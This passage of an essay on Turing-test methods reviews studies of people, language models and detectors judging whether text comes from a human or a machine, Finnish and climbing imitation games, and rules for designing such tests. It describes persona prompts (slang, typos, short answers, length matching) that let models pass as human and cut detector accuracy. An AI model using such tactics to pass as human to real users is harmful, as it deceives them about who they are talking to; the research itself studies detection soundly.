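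The experiment had important limits, since the judges couldn't ask questions and no one had told the models to imitate a person. A prompt that asked for brief answers with a few typing errors would have removed some of the best clues. Garcia and colleagues made similar changes to an older model's answers, and their judges became less accurate. GPT-5 was also judging its own writing, so its high score may not carry over to other models.

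### Was the information there in the live games?

In Jones and Bergen's transcripts, the machine was trying to pass. Hager and colleagues reported that the detector GPTZero was 89% accurate on these transcripts, so they contained a great deal of information that the original judges didn't use.

It seems unfair to blame the judges entirely. GPTZero works partly by measuring how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Nobody can do that in their head during a five-minute chat. The clues also went beyond a few telltale words. A classifier that used only word frequencies got 47%, slightly worse than guessing, while a small language model trained on labelled transcripts got 78%.

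The persona prompt misled people and general-purpose language models in much the same way:

| Judge | Accuracy without persona | Accuracy with persona |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original games | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

GPTZero did about equally well in both cases. Slang and an introverted manner change how a player comes across, but apparently leave enough of the statistical pattern for a detector to find. The persona was therefore a good imitation to a judge who attended to personality, but not to one who measured word choice.

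The pattern reversed for ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time but GPTZero identified only 59% of the time. ELIZA's replies come from fixed rules, so they lack the patterns that GPTZero learned from language models. A detector that works very well on one kind of machine can therefore be nearly useless on another that most people would recognise.

### Captions, conversations and eye movements

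*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports a study with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), describes the experiments. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models in six tasks, including writing image captions, holding a conversation and naming objects in a picture. In most of the tests, judges saw one answer or conversation at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

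The researchers also trained simple classifiers on labelled answers. The table compares them with the human judges in four of the tasks.

| Task | Judge | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | People | 67% | 46% |
| Image captions | Classifier | 72% | 83% |
| Conversations | People | 66% | 47% |
| Conversations | Classifier | 65% | 67% |
| Objects in a picture | People | 53% | 63% |
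| Objects in a picture | Classifier | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | People | 63% | 50% |
| Eye movements | Classifier | 79% | 80% |

In the conversation task, the classifier received only one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange. The classifier outperformed people entirely because it was better at recognising machines. People had a sensitivity of about 0.34 and a bias of about 0.24 towards answering "human".

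Of all the models in the conversations, the chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest for human judges to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Its sentences clearly contained information about their source, and it fooled people because they failed to use that information.

A program could pass the eye-movement task without imitating people well, because the judges had little idea how eyes normally move. They saw where a person or program had looked in an image. As a check, the researchers laid identical eye movements over different images, and judges were right only half the time. They could, however, spot absurd patterns, such as a gaze that never moved.

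The classifiers had an unfair advantage because they had learned from many labelled examples, so the researchers retrained them on the small number of examples that people saw in a version of the experiment with feedback. People then did better than the classifiers with captions, worse with word associations, and about equally well with conversations. A classifier trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's did slightly worse than people. The original results are good evidence that the material contains information that distinguishes humans from machines, but they give little support to the claim that software is a better judge in general.

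Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as the machine. The judge could send each player between one and 20 messages, depending on the game. The judges were right every time, even when the hidden humans tried to imitate a machine.

Being able to ask questions probably helped. But judges were right even when they had only one exchange, which suggests that something gave the machine away immediately. The researchers admit that its replies differed from people's in length and timing, and that it sometimes revealed its identity when a judge asked an unsafe question. In another 188 games, they used a version of Llama 3 without safeguards against such questions. Judges made some mistakes in these games, and did better in longer conversations.

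### The chatbots that almost never said "machine"

Another result from October 2026 looks puzzling if GPT-5 can recognise a machine's answer about 90% of the time. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) describes a study from Paris Cité University, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, in which seven chatbots, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges. Each could ask a hidden player up to ten questions before deciding whether it was a person or an AI. The chatbots identified only three AI players.

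Müller counts these three out of 238 tests, while Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives 98. Both figures make sense if the 238 include tests with human players. Seven judges testing seven AI players, each with two prompts, makes 98 tests, and seven judges testing the study's 20 human players makes another 140. The judges therefore seem to have caught three machines in 98 attempts, or 3%.

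All three had the shorter prompt, which told them only to hide what they were and to write like a person. No judge caught a machine with the longer prompt, which also asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers, and occasional small mistakes.

A judge who said "human" every time would have caught none of the 98 machines but would still have been right in 140 of the 238 tests, or 59%. The chatbot judges caught almost none of the machines, so much of their failure could be a bias toward answering "human". Calculating their sensitivity would also require their false-alarm rate, which is how often they called real people machines. However, they gave AI players an average probability of 88% of being human and real people only 78%, so they had detected some difference but interpreted it the wrong way round.

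This is partly because they asked mostly about emotions, memories and behaviour, and judged mainly by whether the player's personality seemed authentic and its feelings believable. A language model can describe a childhood memory more vividly than a busy researcher can, and all 20 human players were members of the research group. In the few cases where a chatbot recognised a machine, the main clue was that the machine's answers were unusually structured and uniform.

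The conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result is smaller than it looks, because the two tests gave the judge different jobs:

| Test | AI judge | What it judged | Was the machine told to seem human? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 | A pair of written answers | No | About 90% right |
| Hager and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | A pair of transcripts, machine with persona | Yes | 59% right |
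| Paris study | Seven chatbots | One live player | Yes | 3 of 98 machines caught |

GPT-5 had to choose which answer in each pair came from a machine, so it couldn't call both human. The Paris chatbots had no such limit and called nearly every player human. They were also older models, judging players who were trying to deceive them. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the fall in Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% suggests that the instructions to the player matter a lot.

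Other tests found the same leaning. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models judged recordings of spoken dialogue one at a time and averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several called nearly everything human, though one leaned heavily towards "machine". In the group chats in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI judges also called too many players human and did worse than the 17 human participants. For *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were also less accurate than the live judges.

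### Watt's inverted test

In the inverted Turing test, which Stuart Watt proposed in 1996, the machine is the judge, and it passes if it tells people from machines as well as human judges do. According to Hager and colleagues, Watt wanted to test "naive psychology", the everyday ability to recognise minds and work out what others think and feel. A machine with that ability should find the same players convincing as we do.

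Hager and colleagues observe that GPTZero is an awkward case for this idea, because it outperformed the human judges by measuring statistical patterns, with no understanding of what anyone was thinking. French had raised a similar objection in a 1996 reply to Watt. He argued that a mindless program could be a good judge without any psychology, by asking his prepared questions about associations, such as how well "Flugly" suits a teddy bear, and comparing the answers with people's average answers.

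The pass mark is also too easy to reach when people judge badly. The human judges got about 55% of the 557 pairs right. Tossing a coin would come close to that, with about 50% right, give or take two points.

Equally accurate judges don't necessarily reach the same verdicts, either. Two judges who are each right in 70 of 100 games may never be wrong in the same game, in which case they agree on only 40. A test of whether a machine judges people as we do would have to compare the verdicts game by game, including the wrong ones.

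Watt thought that a machine that judged better than people might have a different, more discriminating kind of intelligence. Hager and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for their best AI judges, which were newer than the models they judged and so may have seen plenty of those models' writing during training.

### Should machines replace human judges?

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo goes further than Watt. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), he argues that machines should replace people both as the standard to imitate and as the judges. He draws on generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations, such as pictures of faces, while another learns to tell them from real examples. Competition improves both programs, so the judge gets harder to fool as the imitations get better.

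This would solve a problem with human judges, who kept looking for long answers after GPT-5 had stopped writing them. It would also allow tests of abilities in which machines have overtaken people, where human performance is no longer a useful target. And a program can judge thousands of games without getting tired.

But a program that learns to find any difference will also find differences that don't matter. The classifier identified GPT-5 by its heavier punctuation, which isn't evidence of a lack of intelligence. Block raised the same objection to expert judges who notice a "machinish style", and it is stronger against software that can detect patterns no person would see. Training a machine against such a judge would teach it to hide its punctuation, which wouldn't necessarily make it more intelligent.

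Testing with a machine judge also can't show whether people would be fooled. GPTZero's 89% doesn't help someone who is chatting with GPT-4.5 and doesn't have the detector.

Software is more useful as a second judge of the same transcripts. If people are right half the time and a detector is right in 90% of games, the people missed information in the transcripts. If the detector is also right about half the time, the imitation is probably good, provided earlier tests have shown that the detector can identify similar machines. GPTZero's trouble with ELIZA is a reason to check that first.

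## Must the judge and the hidden human come from the same community?

The San Diego students may have done better than the online judges because they could ask each other about things that only a student there would know. Sociologists have built a version of the imitation game around this kind of shared knowledge, without a machine. One hidden player belongs to a group, such as blind people or Christians, and the other pretends to. A judge who belongs to the group has to say which is which.

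### A game between groups

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, developed the game. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they trace it to the late 1980s, when Collins tried and failed to show that women are better than men at spotting men who pretend to be women. They started again in 2004 with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch.

Collins and Evans wanted to measure what they call interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently about an activity without being able to do it. A sports coach who has never competed or the manager of a technical project may have it. They think people acquire it through long conversation with those who do the activity.

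The judge has to belong to the group because writing the questions requires knowing what members take for granted and outsiders get wrong. The hidden human has to belong too, so that the judge can compare a real member's answers with the pretender's. Segersven and Mannila, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, give the example of Scots who try to tell a fellow Scot from an English person pretending to be Scottish. A judge from Brazil might find both players equally Scottish, and if the hidden human were Welsh, neither player would be a Scot.

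Researchers can also swap which group pretends and which group judges. In one pair of experiments, sighted people pretended to be blind in front of blind judges, and blind people pretended to be sighted in front of sighted judges. The blind pretenders did much better. They had listened to sighted people all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time with blind people.

Judges in these games can be undecided, so researchers score them with an identification ratio:

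identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Suppose 20 judges play one game each, and 12 are right, four are wrong and four are undecided. The ratio is (12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.4. It would be 1 if every judge were right, −1 if every judge were wrong, and about 0 if they all guessed. Halving the ratio and adding 50% gives the judges' accuracy, with each undecided verdict counted as half right, so a ratio of 0.4 means 70% accuracy. Very different results can give a ratio of 0, such as ten right and ten wrong verdicts or 20 undecided ones.

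### A sociologist among physicists

Collins once played the pretender himself, after spending nearly a decade among physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He could discuss their work but couldn't do their calculations. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes how a physicist set seven technical questions for him and a real specialist. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who and two took Collins for the specialist, so the ratio was (0 − 2) ÷ 9 = −0.22.

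The rules helped him by excluding mathematics and personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The researchers also edited out obvious signs of style, and the nine judges couldn't ask their own questions.

In 2015, after some years of less contact with the field, Collins took a longer test. He and eight other people answered eight new questions. Several kinds of marker then graded the shuffled answers from 1 ("does not know" the subject) to 4 ("knows" it). The table gives the average totals out of 32.

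| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists' marks for the best and worst groups differed by ten points, while those of the social scientists in the last column differed by only three, with Collins getting the highest mark. With judges like these, almost anyone could pass as a physicist. General training in physics didn't help the judges much either. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the answers, and one gave every group between 17 and 19.

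The two markers in the middle column weren't physicists, but they knew something about the field from Collins's work and put the groups in the same order as the specialists did. This is evidence against a strict rule that judges must be members, though only weakly, because there were just two markers. Familiarity may partly substitute for membership.

### Does the judge have to be a member?

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, tested this with far more judges. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a road at a junction with traffic lights, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met anyone blind, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. They read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and said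 whether each was genuine. The table gives each group's sensitivity, which measures how well judges separate two sources.

| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

For a judge with no bias, the first column corresponds to accuracies of 68%, 63% and 59%, and the second to 55%, 58% and 63%. Blind judges were best at recognising blind people, and ordinary sighted judges were best at recognising sighted people. The specialists came in between both times, as we would expect if familiarity helps, although their lead over other sighted judges in recognising blind people could be due to chance.

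All the judges read the same descriptions, so differences in the material can't explain this pattern. The experiment probably understates the advantage of belonging to the community, since the judges couldn't ask their own questions. The length of the descriptions also gave outsiders an easy clue. Blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted pretenders' 184, so a judge who knew nothing about blindness could have done fairly well by trusting the longer ones.

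Based on research of this kind, Segersven and Henttonen treat a pass as a relationship between the imitator's fluency in the group's way of talking and the judges' ability to tell members from outsiders. The judges succeed when their ability exceeds the imitator's fluency. The same imitator can therefore pass in one community and fail in another. A group whose members rarely talk to each other may have no shared signs for recognising one another.

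### When the judge and the hidden human share too much

A judge can also know the hidden human so well that the game becomes too easy. "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would expose nearly any impostor at once. Wellyanto and colleagues, whose judges had to recognise a friend or colleague, gave the players a topic to discuss to prevent such questions. In their games between people, one topic was how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and players who asked unrelated personal questions lost their chance of that round's prize. The ban on asking Collins about his supervisor had a similar purpose.

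A question like the one about the birthday tests only whether the machine knows one fact, and a human stranger would fail it too. But if the organisers ban questions about everything the judge and hidden human have in common, they lose the benefit of choosing them from the same group. A question is fair if any member of the group could answer it, whether or not they had met the judge.

Acquaintances have an advantage even without passwords. Wellyanto and colleagues describe the Individual Turing Test, in which a volunteer's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how plausibly the volunteer might have written them. Current methods of imitating a person failed to fool these judges but did far better with strangers.

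### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen put a machine into the sociologists' game in May 2026. They expected it to lose because language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finland also has one of Europe's highest rates of AI use, so the judges might be familiar with how models write.

Earlier games between people gave them another reason. *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018) reports that minorities generally imitate majorities better than the reverse. But even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as members of the majority, which suggested that Finnish judges would be hard to fool.

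The researchers recruited people through Tampere University's participant database. Sixty-six signed up, with an average age of 37, and 36 of them finished. The reward was a raffle for four €50 gift cards, so nobody earned more by judging well.

ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona prompt, which described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who was used to typing quickly on a phone. The prompt's instructions were to keep replies short, use everyday expressions, leave some sentences incomplete and occasionally forget things, and to avoid lists and constant friendly approval.

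Segersven and Henttonen let the model write the prompt so that its score would depend less on their own skill at writing prompts, and so that others could repeat the procedure in other countries. This is a sensible way to make tests comparable, but the model still plays a persona, and the one ChatGPT chose is close to the casual young internet user that Jones and Bergen had written by hand.

The researchers added one instruction, telling the model to make each answer about as long as the hidden human's. (The paper says they matched the number of words, but the prompt asks for a number of characters.) This removed length as a clue, which Zhao's judges had relied on too much. It also helped the machine, since a three-word dismissal from the hidden human showed that a short answer was enough. Segersven and Henttonen accept that this may have made the imitation easier, but they can't say by how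 much.

The judges could ask whatever they liked. Of their 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided, for a ratio of (17 − 16) ÷ 36 = 0.03. The undecided judges had picked a player, but with the lowest of four confidence ratings. Judges also gave a verdict after every question. Of these 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, for a ratio of −0.02.

### Why knowing Finnish didn't help

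The judges had to explain each of the 178 verdicts, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted the explanations by what the judge had relied on.

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal life | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
| What AI can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical presence in the world | 14 | 0.00 |
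| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Language misled the judges. Sixteen of them mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

In one game, the judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player said not to stress about what others think, and used "mee", a colloquial verb form that Segersven and Henttonen translate as "gonna". The other, in more formal Finnish, recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first player because of "mee" and a missing comma, even though the Bitcoin answer was much more specific. The researchers use this exchange to show how style misled people.

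A Finnish judge knows how often Finns write colloquially, but also needs to know how often the machine does. Suppose Finns write colloquially in 40% of their answers, and the judge believes that the machine does so in 10%. If only one of two answers is colloquial, the judge should think it six times as likely to be the person's, since 0.4 × 0.9 is six times 0.1 × 0.6. But if the machine actually writes colloquially in 80% of its answers, the colloquial answer is six times as likely to be the machine's, since 0.8 × 0.6 is six times 0.4 × 0.2. The judge would then usually mistake the machine for the person in such cases, despite being right about how Finns write.

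In games between people, language has been the most reliable clue. An outsider may need years to learn how a group writes, so slang is good evidence of membership. ChatGPT, however, can produce slang on request. Most people who signed up for the Finnish games already used language models, but they had probably seen ChatGPT's usual polite style much more often than its slang.

Collins had made a similar mistake with physics. When he marked the 2015 answers, he thought the other physicists were wrong about why a detector should go underground, because he believed the main reason was to escape the effects of wind on the surrounding air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but specialists had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more. Beliefs about what AI can do go out of date much faster than that.

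The mistake about colloquial Finnish doesn't explain the whole result. Without those 23 verdicts, the judges were right 64 times, wrong 55 times and undecided 36 times, and their ratio was still only 0.06. If they had instead treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of the machine, the ratio for all 178 verdicts would have been 0.12, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%.

Judges who looked for signs of a personal life did somewhat better than chance, but those who tried this at least once were less confident in their final verdicts. This is perhaps because such signs are harder to point to than a missing comma.

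### Did the model pass?

Before the games, Segersven and Henttonen decided that ChatGPT would pass if the judges' final verdicts weren't significantly different from chance. ChatGPT met that criterion, but such a criterion is easy to meet in a small experiment, as with Llama's 70 online games without a persona.

Each judge's final verdict counts as 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if undecided. Over the 36 judges, the mean was 0.03 and the standard deviation was 0.97. The standard error is therefore 0.97/√36, or 0.16, and the 95% interval for the true mean runs from about −0.30 to 0.36.

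That corresponds to an accuracy of anywhere from 35% to 68%. The judges may have been guessing, may have had a moderate ability to pick out the human, close to the 70% in Turing's forecast, or may have been wrong nearly two times out of three. If judges like these were right in 65% of games, an experiment with 36 of them would fail to detect that ability about half the time.

The verdicts after each question are more informative, because there were about five per judge. Averaged by judge, their ratio was −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.15. The upper end corresponds to an accuracy of only 57%, which makes it less likely that the judges could recognise the human well from single answers. Their final verdicts might be more accurate, because they draw on the whole conversation.

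The 36 games are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT 5.2 was hard to detect in Finnish, but much weaker evidence that judges couldn't tell it from a Finn at all. Narrowing the interval for the final ratio to 0.1 either way would take about 360 games. Collins and Evans had the same problem with their games between people. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a page about their European project, says they planned many extra games in Cardiff to find out how large a sample they needed for a stable ratio.

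The Finnish games also had no check like ELIZA. There were no matching games in English, so nobody can say whether Finnish made the machine's task harder.

Finns are also a very broad community. The people who signed up were between 19 and 65, and a judge of 60 may have had little in common with a hidden human of 20 besides the language and the country. They had nothing like the physicists' shared knowledge of detectors, and ChatGPT was trained on a great deal of text about Finland.

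### Climbers and a machine that has never climbed

Rock climbers are a narrower group with more to ask each other about. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study in which climbers tried to tell a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4, using any questions they thought would separate the two. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation, but its answers about bodily experience exposed it. According to Segersven and Mannila, it was convincing on jargon and facts, but not on fear or the discipline of training.

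The model's lack of a body may not explain why it failed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that a computer would need a body to be intelligent, but Collins disagrees, for reasons that come from the same research as the imitation game. He cites Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, spoke completely fluently. Collins thinks a community needs bodies to develop its way of talking about chairs or tennis, but one member can learn to talk that way just by taking part in the conversation.

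Collins and Evans go further and propose that someone who has only talked with practitioners could in principle match them in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and admit it may be wrong. If it's right, the lack of a body needn't have exposed ChatGPT-4. Perhaps the model had learned too little of how climbers talk about being afraid, which they may do with each other at the foot of a cliff but seldom in writing. Collins himself instead says computers are limited because they can't be socialised, meaning they can't join a community and learn from it as a person does.

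The climbing result may already be out of date. In the Finnish games, judges who looked for signs of physical presence did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2. But there were only 14 such verdicts, and the questions didn't come from climbers, so a newer model might still fail when climbers judge it.

The pilot also doesn't show whether the judges needed to be climbers. An experimenter could find out by using Arsal's design to give the same transcripts to climbers and to people who have never climbed. If only the climbers noticed that the fear sounded wrong, belonging to the group would have made the difference. If both groups noticed, the machine would have failed at something more general than climbing.

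## What would a fully specified test have to state?

Segersven and Henttonen say a result depends on four things: the model's knowledge of the community it imitates, its prompt, the signs members of that community use to recognise each other, and the judges' understanding of what AI can do. The question of whether a machine passes the Turing test doesn't specify any of them. To get a result with a definite meaning, an experimenter has to settle all four, and the passing score, before the first game.

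### Starting with the claim

One claim precise enough to test is that Llama 3.1 405B, with a particular prompt, is indistinguishable from British adults to British adult judges after 15 minutes of typed conversation, to within ten percentage points. An experimenter who changes the prompt, the people or the time limit is testing a different claim and needs new games.

The claim should name the exact version of the machine. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen ran their longer games, so they couldn't test it again. A model that anyone can download, such as Llama, avoids this problem.

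The experimenter should also publish the whole prompt and say how many others they tried. Suppose they try 20 prompts in 20 games each, and the machine has a 40% chance of winning each game, whichever prompt it uses. It will still win about 60% of its trial games with the luckiest prompt. Only games played after the experimenter has chosen the prompt should count towards the result.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complain that the rules of the imitation game "say nothing about the judge", although a machine's success depends on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. They mention research showing that American women use more colour words than men. In the man-woman game, a judge who knew this could look for the player who wrote "crimson" instead of "red". Turing did ask for an average judge, so the complaint is a little unfair,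 but an experimenter can't tell from "average" whom to recruit.

### The conditions of play

Most of the remaining rules are simple to write down. The table gives an example of each.

| Condition | Example of a rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Invite people at random from the stated populations, and report how many refuse or drop out | People who finish may differ from people who don't |
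| Hidden human's task | Answer truthfully, decline private questions if you like, and help the judge | A contradiction or a refusal is a clue only if the judge knows the rules |
| Judge's task | Ask every judge to pick the machine, in the same words | Zhao and colleagues found that judges do worse when asked to pick the human |
| Pay | Give both people a bonus when the judge is right | The hidden human has a reason to help |
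| What the judge knows | Each player's possible age range and country | A claim to be 13 means little unless the judge knows whether children are playing |
| What the machine knows | The same instructions and background as the hidden human | Ignorance of the rules would expose it |
| Practice | Two games with a different machine, and no feedback until the end | Feedback would give the machine better judges in later games |
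| Messages | One length limit, and a delay before each of the machine's replies | Speed and layout can expose a machine, or make a person look like one |
| Position | Put the human on the left in a random half of games | Some judges favour one side |
| Time | Fifteen minutes for everybody, with no early finish | Unsure judges would otherwise take longer, which hides any benefit of time |

Jones and Bergen's first two-party experiment shows what can happen without a bonus for playing well. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* lists the lack of any reward among the experiment's weaknesses, along with hidden humans who pretended to be an AI. Some judges gave this behaviour as their reason for deciding that the player was human. Other judges mentioned that they knew the person they were talking to. Jones and Bergen removed those games, but couldn't remove the ones in which a judge recognised a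 friend and didn't mention it.

A judge's preference for one side is easy to overlook. In *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that have to expose software bugs, two language models compared planted bugs with real ones and picked the more realistic one in each pair. One model chose the left-hand bug 53% of the time and the other 55%. The researchers showed each pair twice, with the sides swapped. A live judge can't play the same game twice, so the experimenter has to choose the sides at random.

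A judge who meets the same machine in several games might also notice that one player is always an introverted 19-year-old. An earlier version of Jones and Bergen's three-party study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), describes this risk. Each judge met two models that shared a persona, so Jones and Bergen planned to check whether judges were more accurate with the second model. The risk is greater when a judge meets the same machine in every game. The experimenter could write several personas and use each one once per judge, but the claim would then be about that set of persona prompts instead of a single prompt.

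### Controls

The experimenter needs some games with a program that the judges ought to catch, and should decide in advance how often they must catch it. *WitnessGym* used deliberately clumsy bugs for this purpose and required a judge to be right about at least 80% of them, with the lower end of the 95% interval above 50%. The two models scored 92% and 84.5%.

By the same rule, Jones and Bergen's students would pass with 82% against ELIZA, as would the judges in the 15-minute games with 83%. The online judges in the five-minute games would fail with 73%. Some of them may have picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude rather than because they weren't paying attention, but their verdicts on better machines still deserve a little less trust.

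ELIZA is easy to spot, so a hint is a more sensitive check. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), 50 psychology students tried to tell an AI patient's dialogues from those of people acting as patients. One condition included a hint, because the researchers reasoned that if it helped, the task could reveal subtle differences.

The experimenter could tell a random quarter of the judges something true about the machine, such as that it uses more slang than most people. If these judges did much better than the others, the conversations must have contained information that the others missed. If they did no better, the machine might be a very good imitation or the hint might be useless. The main result should exclude these judges' games.

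The last control is a game between two people, in which the judge still has to call one of them a machine. Hayes and Ford object that half of all people would fail a test with this rule. These games are still useful as a control because they show how much people differ in how often they win. If Tom wins 80% of his games against other people and Ruth wins 25%, a machine that wins 60% is within the ordinary human range. If the test includes these games, the experimenter can't honestly tell the judges that every game includes a machine, but can say that most do.

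### Separating the judge from the hidden human

In Jones and Bergen's games, the judge and the hidden human always came from the same group. To separate the effect of the judge from that of the hidden human, the experimenter should run all four pairings of students and online participants. Each judge could play eight games, four with students and four with online participants, and never meet the same person twice. Each hidden human would face four judges from each group. The pay, the prompt and the rules would stay the same.

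The experimenter can then fit this model to the verdicts:

log odds that judge *j* identifies human *h* = *m* + *aS* + *bT* + *cST* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ₕ + *w*ⱼₕ

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70% and about −0.85 at 30%. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *S* is 1 if the judge is a student and 0 if not, and *T* is the same for the hidden human.
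- *m* is the result when online participants judge each other.
- *a* is the students' advantage as judges, and *b* is how much easier they are to recognise.
- *c* is the extra advantage when both people are students, for example because they know the same lunch places.
- *u*ⱼ is the skill of one particular judge, and *v*ₕ is how recognisable one particular hidden human is, each compared with others of the same kind.
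- *w*ⱼₕ is anything special to that pair, such as a shared hobby.

Against Llama with a persona, judges were right in about 35% of the online games and 55% of the student games. The log odds are −0.62 and 0.20, a difference of 0.82, so *a* + *b* + *c* must be 0.82. Any three numbers with that sum fit Jones and Bergen's data equally well.

Mixed games would supply the missing information. If students identified online participants in 45% of games (log odds of −0.20), *a* would be 0.42. If online judges also identified students in 40% of games, *b* would be 0.21, leaving 0.19 for *c*. About half the students' advantage would then come from better judging, and the rest from being more recognisable and having more in common with each other.

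The last three terms describe individuals and pairs. The experimenter needs to estimate only how widely their values spread, not each exact value. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for *u* and 1 for *v*, in games where the average accuracy is 50%. A judge one standard deviation above average would be right in 62% of games, while a hidden human one standard deviation above average would be identified in 73%. The choice of hidden humans would then affect the result more than the choice of judges.

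Research on lie detection gives some reason to expect this. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) describes an analysis by Bond and DePaulo that combined 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 people who lied or told the truth. One measure of consistency, which is 1 for a perfectly stable trait, was only 0.13 for judges' accuracy but 0.67 for how easily judges could read a speaker. Law and colleagues found the same pattern in two studies of their own, one of which had English speakers judge people speaking German.

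Detecting lies is a different task from detecting machines, and some people are clearly better than others at recognising machine-written text. But an experimenter who recruits hundreds of judges and only a few hidden humans risks a large sampling error. If the true rates at which people are identified as human have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for two hidden humans will typically be about 11 points off the population average, however many games they play. With 70 hidden humans, this error falls to about two points.

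Ordinary sample-size calculations don't account for this problem. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that they treat the material people respond to as fixed, when it is a sample that could have turned out differently. In the imitation game, that material includes the hidden humans.

The pairing term *w* is the hardest to estimate. The tutorial *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains that *w* can't be separated from chance when each participant sees each item only once. Jones and Bergen never matched the same two people twice, so *w* can't be estimated from their data either. Repeating some pairs would help, but a judge might recognise someone from an earlier conversation. Most experimenters should probably leave *w* combined with chance and rely on *c*, which captures what students in general share and can be estimated without repeated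 pairs.

### The trouble with finding nothing

Hayes and Ford also object on statistical grounds. They write that psychology students learn early on "never to design an experiment to detect nothing". The imitation game is such an experiment, because the machine succeeds when the judge fails to detect a difference. The experimenter can't say how hard the judge should have looked, and a critic can always say that a judge who looked harder, or differently, would have found a difference.

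Jones and Bergen accept that their criterion for passing has this weakness, and point to ELIZA as evidence that their judges could detect a difference when there was one. This reasonably answers the suspicion that everybody was guessing at random, but it doesn't show how large a difference the test could have missed.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that researchers can fail to find a significant difference either because there is no difference large enough to matter or because the sample is too small to reveal one. Under the usual criterion, a small experiment like the Finnish one therefore favours the machine.

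Hayes and Ford add that a test designed to find no difference can't measure partial progress. They imagine a man who seems feminine in 90% of what he says and still loses nearly every game. This part of their objection is weaker, because win rates form a scale. ELIZA scored 23% and GPT-4.5 scored 73%, although a nearly convincing man would still score close to zero against a very good judge.

### Testing for "close enough"

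An experiment can show that a machine's win rate is close to 50%, but not that it is exactly 50%. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method. The experimenter first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as unimportant. With a margin of ten points around 50%, the experimenter has to show that the machine's true win rate is between 40% and 60%.

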